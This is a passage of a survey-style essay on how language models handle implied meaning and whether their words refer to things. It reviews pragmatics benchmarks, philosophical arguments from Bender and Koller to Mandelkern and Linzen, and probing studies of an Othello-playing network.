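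GPT-4 matched the human average of 86.5 per cent when the prompt showed it how to reason step by step. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." Given five examples without reasoning, GPT-4 took this to mean "no" in all six wordings of the test. When it reasoned step by step, it concluded in five of the six that there is a bus, though perhaps not a dependable one.

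Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people. The smallest models did no better than chance. The best, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some tasks but had trouble with humour, irony and replies that openly break one of Grice's maxims. When text-davinci-002 was wrong, it usually chose the literal answer, as people did when they were wrong. Size explained only part of the differences between models, since two three-billion-parameter models tuned on different collections of tasks had clearly different scores.

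### Taking an implicature back

If a model has inferred what a speaker means, its interpretation should change when the speaker cancels the implicature. Suppose Bo offers to help, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo will conclude that Cai needs help. If Aya adds that Cai must have taken care of it by now, Bo should no longer conclude that.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, assembled 271 implicatures, each with a remark that cancels it. Models had to say whether an interpretation was true or false. They recognised an implicature if they found "true" more probable, and they recognised its cancellation if the probability of "true" then fell. The table gives results, in per cent, for 144 short exchanges, mostly from earlier tests, and 50 passages from recorded telephone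 conversations:

| | Implicature, short exchanges | Implicature, telephone | Cancellation, short exchanges | Cancellation, telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 77.1 | 42.0 | 95.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 80.6 | 44.0 | 81.9 | 36.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 78.0 | 97.2 | 92.0 |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models fall well short of people, especially on natural conversation. But the figures for telephone conversations are less reliable than they look, because the right answer to every implicature question is "true", so the score partly measures a model's tendency to answer "true". The smallest Qwen 3 model always chose "false" and scored zero. The four-billion-parameter version matched people at 78 per cent, while the eight-billion-parameter version scored 42 per cent.

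GPT-5.4's low score for cancellation may also be due to how it was measured. The researchers couldn't read the model's probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If GPT-5.4 said "false" all ten times before the cancelling remark, the count of "true" answers could not fall, so the model failed the item. For Qwen and Llama, even a tiny drop in the probability of "true" counted as a success.

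The human scores come from a third method. People rated on a seven-point scale how likely each interpretation was, and an implicature counted as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' usual level. Half of the items included a remark that cancelled the implicature, which lowered that level, so even a middling rating could count as recognition.

In a control that presented interpretations without the utterances, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every interpretation of the form "some, but not all". One was that some but not all places charge a lot of tax, which anyone might believe without hearing the conversation. A high score on such items is therefore very weak evidence that a model inferred the meaning from the utterance. Cancelling the implied meaning is a better test because a prior belief can't explain why a model changes its answer. After cancellation, Qwen 3 32B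 with reasoning lowered its probability for 97.8 per cent of the "some" items, and people lowered their ratings for all of them.

### Sitcoms in English and Chinese

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 943 items in English and 943 in Mandarin. Most of the English items come from the tests that Ruis and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used, and the researchers adapted these for Chinese readers. Sixty new items in each language use dialogue from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*, and cover the three areas where earlier models had done worst.

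On the older English stories, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97.5 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 88.0. On the English yes-or-no exchanges, Gemini scored 85.8 per cent, close to the human average that Ruis and colleagues had found on a large sample of them. The sitcom items were harder for every model:

| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
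|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

Gemini beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks, even though Cao and colleagues had turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning. Only ten people took the test in each language, and each task has about 20 items, so small differences mean little. Gemini's lead in humour may also come partly from memorization, because the right answer is the punchline from the script, which may have been in its training text. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes, but they kept the wording of the dialogue.

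The models' mistakes were more literal than people's. For ironic remarks in Chinese, about 76 per cent of the models' errors came from taking the remark at face value, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Literal errors made up a smaller share of the models' mistakes when prompts told them to think about the speaker's state of mind, and a slightly larger share when they were given a general instruction to think step by step.

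The language of the training text probably matters too. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67.4 per cent in English and 70.7 in Chinese. The other four, three of them Llama models, averaged 66.1 in English and 56.3 in Chinese. Only about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training data was in languages other than English. But the two groups differ in many other ways, which could also help explain the gap.

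### Judging, producing and disagreeing with people

In all these tests, models interpret what somebody else has said. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared this with choosing what to say. They used presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king, and a good reply points out that it doesn't.

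In one set of German questions with false presuppositions, Mistral-7B rejected the presupposition only 2 per cent of the time, but it was right for over 30 per cent of replies when asked to judge whether they had accepted the presupposition. The judging task was easier because the prompt stated the false presupposition, which the model had to detect without help when answering.

A second task tested choices such as "the sun" or "a sun". "A sun" sounds odd because everyone knows there is only one. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points better at judging such sentences than at filling in the right word. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always filled in the right word but scored 14 and 18 points lower, respectively, when judging sentences. Filling a gap is close to what base models learn to do, while judging also requires working out what the researcher means by "appropriate".

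A model that disagrees with people isn't always wrong. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people and four models to rate how likely a presupposition was to be true. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may suggest only that Jack has a wetsuit if he dives. GPT-5 rated this presupposition 6 out of 7, and gave the same rating to Sara having a wetsuit after reading "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit." Overall, its ratings didn't correlate significantly with people's.

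Liking coffee has nothing to do with owning a wetsuit, so the theory behind the experiment predicts that listeners will take the second sentence to mean that Sara simply has one. GPT-5's average ratings were higher for unrelated pairs like this than for related ones, but Azin and colleagues still think it was relying on the words "his" and "her". People gave higher ratings to the related pairs, perhaps because they found the unrelated ones too odd to trust.

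### A game of clues

In the game Wavelength, one player sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a short clue. The other player guesses the number. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 such problems and 708 people. In this example, the chosen clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people did, and the guesses of the best model in each family had a correlation of more than 0.9 with people's average guesses.

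Giving clues was harder. When Qwen3 32B wrote the clues, people's guesses were off by 15.5 points on average, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people. For 60 on a scale from short to long, the model's clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84. When the clue was "Hollywood movie", written by a person, people guessed 59.

The researchers improved the model's clues by having it consider 32 candidates and imagine how a listener would take each one. The probability of choosing clue $u$ for number $s$ was then

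$$P(u \mid s) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s)\,P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u)$$

Each clue's score is the probability that the model would generate it, multiplied by the probability that a listener would guess the right number from it. If these values are 0.6 and 0.1 for one clue, and 0.2 and 0.5 for another, the scores are 0.06 and 0.10. The model now favors the second clue, although it was more likely to generate the first. This is a simple version of the informative speaker in Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's theory.

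Combined with step-by-step reasoning, the method reduced people's average error to 11.6 points. When Qwen3 32B did the guessing, its error was 6.8 points with the model's clues and 9.9 with the human ones. People still understood the human clues better, but those clues had an advantage because the researchers had used people's guesses to pick the best one for each problem.

### What conversations on the page preserve

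People rarely write down what a speaker meant by a remark, but text often records what happened next. Hu and colleagues give the example of a character who closes a window after someone says "It's cold in here". A model that learns to predict such events has to connect the remark with the implied request. A listener's reaction is only indirect evidence of what the speaker intended, because listeners can misunderstand, but transcripts sometimes include the speaker's correction. White lies and irony are harder to learn about because writers seldom explain them, though a description of a character's mood may hint at them.

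Much of the other evidence is never written down. A transcript usually leaves out tone of voice, and it doesn't explain why "just like Berlin" is an insult between two friends who once went there together. It also ends before anyone finds out whether the person who said "We must have lunch" ever called. The test items supply some of this missing evidence by describing the situation in words, so the limit on how well a bare utterance can be interpreted doesn't apply to them.

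Children can also learn from tone, shared history and the consequences of what is said, and they seem to need far fewer words than language models. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on at most 10 million or 100 million tokens, amounts meant to be comparable with a child's experience of language. Each of the 2,250 test items has a question and two answers, one good and one that breaks a maxim or is impolite. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", for example, one speaker says "With milk" and another says "In a cup." A model is right if it gives the good answer a higher probability per token than the other.

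The models trained on smaller corpora scored between 50 and 65 per cent, and those trained on larger ones between 58 and 70. Children aged six and seven had scored 86 per cent on the original 25 items, where they had to pick out the puppet that gave the silly answer. But there were only eight children, and picking out a silly answer is a different task from predicting a likely one. A model may also give "in a cup" a high probability just because the phrase is common. Still, one would expect this gap if children learn a lot about conversation from things that text leaves out.

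### Base models and post-training

More text can make up for part of this gap. Askari and colleagues also tested OLMo-1B, a base model trained on three trillion tokens, at least 30,000 times as many as the small models had. It scored 79 per cent without any post-training, so a base model can learn many of the norms of conversation just by predicting text. It beat the children at judging how much information to give, but scored only 67 per cent on politeness, where the children scored 93.

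Post-training may add to this knowledge or make it easier to use. Instruction tuning raised the score in the comparison of Cohere's two models, but that result doesn't show which explanation is right. *PUB* (2024), a later set of pragmatic tests, found that tuned models did better than base models at small sizes, but the gap shrank as the models grew until the two did about equally well. This suggests that large base models already have much of the ability, and that the early results partly reflect how hard it was to get base models to show it.

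A better prompt can also help a model use more of what it learned in training. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and told models to reason accordingly. Accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o passed the human score. In larger models, just naming the theory added one to three points. Grice's theory was presumably in the training text, but the models didn't apply it until the prompt mentioned it.

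Some of what post-training adds may be new information, since ordinary text seldom records which of two answers people found more useful. Every model in *PILAPS* had already been instruction-tuned, so Gemini's recent high scores reflect the combined effect of text and post-training, and we can't tell from them how well a base model could have done with the text alone.

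## Whether words learned from text refer to things

A model that has learned what English sentences entail, and what speakers imply by them, has learned a good deal about how words relate to one another. This leaves open whether its words refer to anything, as "cat" refers to cats.

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Suppose Nora has read only one sentence about Almaty, in an old magazine: "Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan." That stopped being true in 1997, when the government moved to the city now called Astana. If Nora repeats the sentence to a friend, she says something false about Almaty rather than something true about Astana, even though Astana is the city that fits her belief. A language model trained on the same magazine could produce the same sentence, and philosophers disagree about whether its word "Almaty" would also refer to the city.

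### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued, in "Climbing towards NLU", that no system can learn meaning from text alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on paper or sounds. A corpus contains only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents. An intent is what someone wants to achieve with an utterance, and it usually concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), each made up of an expression and an intent.
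3. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.
4. A learner who receives only expressions, and nothing from outside language, has no way to discover which intents go with them.

It follows that form alone cannot teach meaning. A thought experiment about an octopus is meant to make the last premise convincing. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

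The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea. But it couldn't build the catapult, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. A asks for advice, and the octopus can't give any that would help. Bender and Koller think its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A was interpreting them.

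The bear attack is a poor test of what text can teach, because the octopus had heard only two people, who had presumably never discussed bears. Many people have written about surviving bear attacks, and current chat assistants can repeat their advice. Bender and Koller could accept this and still argue that the reader supplies the meaning of the advice.

Bender and Koller's last premise is also too strong. People choose their words based on what they intend, so the words carry information about those intents, and a learner could in theory recover entailments from text. They have a better case about links between words and things, since the octopus in their thought experiment would never encounter a coconut, however many messages it read.

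### A dictionary with no pictures

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every word the learner looks up is defined by more words to look up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that Harnad was asking how a computer's symbols could have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on a person to interpret them. In SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that moved virtual blocks, "block" corresponded to a block because the programmer had set it up that way.

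A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. These vectors aren't arbitrary symbols, but their similarity is still a relation between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think Harnad's problem also applies to vectors, and they call this the "vector grounding problem".

Coelho Mollo and Millière also separate referential grounding, which connects a representation with what it represents, from four other things that researchers call grounding: links to the senses, to other words, to what speakers have established between them, and to a body of knowledge. A chatbot that looks up Almaty in an encyclopedia is linked to a body of knowledge, but the lookup gives it only more words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters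 here, but argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière haven't solved the problem.

### Meaning without reference

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that meaning requires a link to things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that it comes from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. For example, nobody has seen a prime number, but people understand the term by connecting it with division, whole numbers and so on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey of the debate, gives "justice" and "quark" as further examples. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell from a model's training data or objective whether it has meanings, and must examine how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, the octopus argument fails, because it relies only on what the octopus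 received.

On this view, "Almaty" gets its meaning for Nora from a few connections, to "capital", "Kazakhstan" and perhaps "city". A model trained on travel guides and Kazakh newspapers has many more, so the word might have a richer meaning for the model. But Nora's connections don't explain why she was talking about Almaty, since "capital of Kazakhstan" describes Astana. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they separate meaning from reference, but they then need another way to explain why her sentence is false.

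Inferentialism, a related view, holds that a sentence's meaning depends on what people may infer from it and what they may infer it from. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even on this view, meaning requires some contact with the world. People move from seeing a cat to saying "This is a cat", and from hearing "Mind the cat" to stepping over it. A text-only model can learn the inferences between sentences, but not the steps from perception to language or from language to action. Nora can take those steps with "city", though not with "Almaty".

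Gvoždiak (2025) reports in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that Reto Gubelmann holds that the meaning of an utterance depends on a community's norms for using it, not on its relation to objects. These norms leave traces in text that a model can learn, so Gubelmann thinks the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models.

### Names with histories

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that reference depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, a position called externalism. In Kripke's picture, somebody names a thing, other people learn the name from them, and the chain continues to the present. Putnam added a division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm", because they rely on people who can.

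Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences. But the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so inferences alone can't determine reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They compare ants whose tracks happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a student who texts the same words after reading them in an article. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anybody. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is wrong, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. The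 difference is that he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Nora's "Almaty" refers in the same way.

The text in a corpus also has this kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history can fix what a word refers to whether or not the model has access to it. Bender and Koller's conclusion is about what a system can learn, but a word might refer to a city even if its user could never find out which one.

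The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know, but they reject several reasons for excluding it. If membership requires drawing normal inferences from a word, models are good at that. Requiring speakers to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs would exclude Luke too, and requiring them to think explicitly about their community and its words would exclude small children. A weaker requirement is that the speaker implicitly intends to use the word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen say it is an open question whether a model can have such an intention.

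Nora has seen other cities, so Mandelkern and Linzen remove that advantage by imagining Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If he learned to write normal messages, including "Get me out of here!", most people would probably accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example is a persuasive argument against the idea that reference requires sensory experience of the world. It helps less with the question of intentions, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and it is easy to credit him with the intentions that are in dispute for a model.

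### Does each speaker need an intention?

Kripke did think intentions were necessary. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, quotes his condition that someone who receives a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person who passed it on. This condition rules out cases such as Nora naming her cat "Almaty" because she likes the sound. A causal chain still connects the city to her use of the word, but she is talking about her cat. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) likewise objects that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to others.

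Ostertag also argues that a word's history alone doesn't settle what it refers to. H₂O has always been involved in people's use of "water", but so has oxygen, because every sample of water contains it. The history therefore doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. The same is true of the name "Almaty", since every event that connected it with the city also involved the ground beneath the city.

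Relying on experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists mean slightly different things by "water" when they warm a flask in a water bath and when they run an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. An externalist would have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to the right uses.

This is a good argument against history alone, but it shows only that someone's intentions or habits must have settled what the word stood for. A later user might inherit what earlier speakers settled. To exclude models, a critic also needs Kripke's condition that every new user intends to keep the reference the same. Ostertag doesn't insist on that condition. He accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

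Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that the words could also refer without the model being a member of the community, because the model copies them from meaningful text and combines them in ways that depend on whether that text was intelligible. A reprint of Nora's magazine still refers to Almaty, though a printing press has no intentions. Unlike a press, a model also writes new sentences, so the comparison is only partial.

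### Whether words or people refer

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist starting point. As internalists, they explain meaning through what goes on in individual minds. They argue that a chain of use may explain what "Peano" or "water" refers to, but that "democracy" and "love" don't trace back to any object. They also ask what place a model's "here" could refer to, and whom its "us" could include.

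These examples limit the scope of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, but they don't refute it for names. Baggio and Murphy make a more basic objection, taken from the philosopher Peter Strawson, that people, rather than words, refer to things. The letters from Luke's phone are the same as those from the ants, but they prompt different thoughts because the reader assumes that Luke meant something by them. On this account, Nora herself refers to Almaty, using her own mental picture of the world. A model has no communicative intentions, so neither it nor its words refer to anything. Baggio and Murphy doubt that even people achieve the direct contact between words and the world that externalists describe.

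They also see a problem with the sceptical view. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, which is false, people want to be able to say so. If the sentence meant nothing in itself, it would be false only under some reader's interpretation, and readers may differ. Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's sentence can be about Peano, in the same sense as a person's, without the model referring to him, so people can check the sentence against the facts. An externalist might reply that being about Peano in this sense is most of what people want from reference.

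### What feedback might add

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words. Drawing on theories of how brains represent things, they argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

A state that merely carries information can't be mistaken. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but a missing ring isn't an error, because the rings didn't develop in order to record age. If training has selected a state for tracking something, however, the state can fail to track that thing and so misrepresent it.

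Text meets the first condition because the people who write it live in the world and respond to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people, too, depend on indirect chains to learn about quarks or ancient cities, though they have direct contact with many other things. Post-training can supply the selection. If developers reward a model for answering "Astana" when users ask for the capital of Kazakhstan, they strengthen the internal states that help produce this answer. Whether the answer deserves the reward depends on a fact about Kazakhstan, so those states acquire the function of tracking that fact.

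This works best when developers reward answers for being correct. If the people rating the answers had read Nora's magazine, they would reward "Almaty", and training would favour states that track what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may need states that track where the pieces are.

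On their account, training on images is not necessary for reference, and it is not sufficient either, because a model trained on pictures might represent only patterns of pixels. They are more interested in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movement together. Training these models favours some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. They also warn that any content in a model's states may not match human concepts, since the model learned under such different pressures.

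Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that feedback matters so much, arguing that it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its representations largely intact. Schüle notes that earlier GPT models had similar language abilities before developers used such training. Feedback could still give an existing state a new function by preserving it because it is accurate, but it is odd for a state to gain a reference without changing.

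Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives an extreme case of this oddity. Suppose a base model is already so good at conversation that feedback changes none of its parameters. The chat version is then identical to the base model, except that it has been through feedback. If people copied both models and shared the copies online, only some of the identical files would refer to things, which Søgaard finds absurd.

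Externalists may be less troubled, because they already accept that people on Earth and Twin Earth could be alike yet refer to different liquids. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history. Since Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that prediction is sometimes enough for reference, they need not say that only chat versions refer.

### Where the views part

Søgaard distinguishes positions on which models have only relations between pieces of text from those on which their words also refer to things. Reference may come from internal causes, such as a structure in the model that matches the structure of the world, or from external ones, such as training data and users. Søgaard argues for accepting the relations and both sources of reference. Internal structure seems a natural way to fix what colour words refer to, and chains of use seem better suited to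 names.

His main objection to relying on external causes alone is that almost any model would qualify. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be at the end of a causal chain going back to Almaty. Two models trained on the same data might also both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it connects slamming with doors and the other because it connects Benny with them. The first seems to understand the sentence better. This is a fair objection to an account of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words could refer, and Nora refers to Almaty while understanding almost nothing about it.

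The views impose different requirements on a speaker who uses the name "Almaty":

| Requirement | Who relies on it | Nora | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience that connects some words with things | Harnad, Bender and Koller | Yes, with other cities | No |
| A causal chain from the city | Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen, Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | Yes, through its corpus |
| Membership of a community that uses the name | Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes | Disputed |
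| A suitable intention | Kripke, Baggio and Murphy | Yes | Disputed |
| Internal states selected for carrying information about the city | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Presumably | Possibly, and more plausibly after feedback |

Nora meets every requirement, so nearly everyone can agree that she refers to Almaty, even if they disagree about why. Cases like hers and Luke's show that a speaker doesn't need true beliefs about a thing or direct contact with it, but they can't show which of the remaining requirements matters. Izzy's case is more informative because he lacks the experience but presumably has the rest. Nobody has an equally clear case of a speaker who lacks only the intention, and current models don't provide one because they differ from people in many other ways.

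### What experiments could settle

In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The same work describes Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical, and that researchers should study models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments. Her view is right for some of the disagreements.

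One question is whether text gives a model an internal structure that matches anything outside the text. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries without using any translations, by aligning the word vectors of two languages. This works because words for similar things occupy similar positions in both sets. Other studies have matched words with representations of images, and some have looked for internal maps of space and colour.

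Such results weaken Harnad's comparison with a dictionary, since a learner with enough text in two languages could match many of their words without knowing either language. However, matching words with the output of an image model connects one representation with another, rather than with the things themselves. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference. An old objection to such theories is that it is too easy to find some structure that matches another. Søgaard replies that the method of measuring distance between a model's vectors is fixed, so a close match isn't trivial, and that models with better matches tend to perform better.

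Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have distinguished a word's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same person but differ in sense. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, argues that studies of language models' internal activity suggest the models encode both sense and reference.

Experiments could also test something close to an intention to defer. If a friend tells Nora that Almaty is no longer the capital, she will probably say that she was wrong about Almaty, not that she had meant Astana all along. Researchers could give models many such corrections and see whether the models keep using the name for the same city. They could also compare a model's internal states before and after feedback, which would bear on the dispute between Schüle and Coelho Mollo and Millière.

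Even perfect results would not settle every disagreement. If a model handled every correction as Nora does, a philosopher who thinks that intentions require consciousness could still deny that it had any. Piantadosi and Hill's opponents could accept everything the two claim about conceptual roles and still refuse to call those roles meaning. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, propose a more practical standard. People attribute understanding and intentions to one another because it helps them predict behaviour, and it may sometimes be reasonable to do the same with models. This standard could justify crediting a model with the intention to use "Almaty" as other people do. It couldn't distinguish between Søgaard's two identical models, because they would behave the same way even though only one had been through feedback.

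## What text reveals about the world it describes

The text a language model learns from contains a lot of information about Almaty, whether or not the model's word "Almaty" refers to the city. Timetables give the length of the train journey to Astana, and travel writers mention the mountains to the south. Someone who had never seen Kazakhstan could use details like these to draw a rough map of it.

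The blogger Philosophy Bear (2022), in an essay first written in 2019, makes the optimistic argument that a good enough statistical model of language is also a model of the world. On this view, language is useful because its patterns mirror patterns in the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Philosophy Bear adds that modelling is transitive: "if x models y, and y models z, then x models z". The essay's main example is a version of GPT-2 trained on written records of chess games. For that model, the rules of chess are the grammar of the notation, so learning the grammar amounts to learning the game.

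The weak point is the claim that models are transitive. The London Underground map shows the order of the stations on each line but not the true distances between them, so a perfect copy will give the right order and the wrong distances. It will also reproduce features that belong only to the map, such as the colours of the lines. Modelling is transitive only for the features that every step preserves. Similarly, a model of text can capture the features of the world that affect what people write, but it will also learn things that come from the writers, such as reporting bias. Philosophy Bear accepts part of this, noting that strictly only true sentences mirror the world and that ordinary language fits the world much more loosely than chess notation fits chess.

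### Worlds that text cannot tell apart

Which features survive is a question about evidence. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two ways the world might be, and let $P(t \mid w)$ be the probability that people would write text $t$ if the world were $w$. If texts are independent of one another once the state of the world is fixed, a reader who has seen $n$ of them should compare the two possibilities like this:

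$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_n)}{P(w_2 \mid t_1,\dots,t_n)} = \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(t_i \mid w_1)}{P(t_i \mid w_2)}$$

If every text has the same probability in both worlds, every factor in the product is 1, so no amount of text can change the odds between the two worlds. Statisticians say that the state of the world is not identifiable from such data.

Suppose a reader knows that the village of Ashby is 3 kilometres due north of Barton, and that a third village, Corley, is 4 kilometres either due east or due west of Barton. The two possible maps are mirror images, and Corley is 5 kilometres from Ashby on both. If people write only about distances, a reader who starts out thinking east and west equally likely will still think so after a million texts, because both maps fit everything anyone has written.

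Now suppose that one text in 1,000 mentions which side of Barton Corley is on, and that nine in ten of these mentions are right. Each mention multiplies the odds in favour of the side it names by nine. Three that agree make the odds 729 to 1, and a reader can expect to find about three mentions in 3,000 texts. Given enough text, a small difference between the worlds is therefore sufficient to tell them apart. But if the mentions were right only half the time, the odds would again never move.

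A base model may not make full use of such evidence. A model that gives "east" and "west" equal probability does about 0.53 bits worse than the best possible predictor on each text that mentions the side. Averaged over all the texts, the difference is only about 0.0005 bits per text, so training does little to reward a model for extracting this information from the corpus.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, also treat text as partial evidence about hidden states of the world. They argue that different states can produce similar sentences, so text alone doesn't determine the state, and more data may not help. Their premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A fair coin and a bent one can both land heads, yet a long record of tosses will distinguish them. More text is useless only when every text is as likely under one state as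 under the other, which is a much stronger condition than sharing some sentences.

The relations between words can fit several situations. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in passages with invented strings, leaving small words like "the" and endings like "-ing". One passage was a new Reddit post by someone who had bought *ontbijtspek* (breakfast bacon) and wanted to know whether people in the Netherlands eat it raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version into a question about whether people in the United States consider the flavouring MSG safe to eat. Nearly every detail was wrong, but the question was still about a puzzled shopper who had bought an unfamiliar food. When the researchers put back the phrase "the Netherlands", o3 recovered almost the whole post, though it changed the pork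 to beef. The structure had narrowed the possibilities to a family of similar situations, and the country's name ruled out most of them.

### A board recovered from a list of moves

Board games are a convenient test because researchers know the hidden state exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A game record lists only the squares where the players put their discs. It doesn't show the color of each disc at any point, although the legal moves depend on this.

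Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or tell it that the squares formed a grid. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised games. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all games, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

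They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's internal activations. The best probe got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

This result shows that the state of the board can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from any complete record of the moves. The same kind of probe was right about nearly three quarters of the squares even with an untrained network. This comparison makes it likely that training produced something new, but doesn't show whether it affects the predictions.

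Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its record of the board to predict moves. They edited the activations in the middle of a prediction until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with one white disc turned black. The predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers judged the unedited predictions against the new board. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach, which could not have appeared in training.

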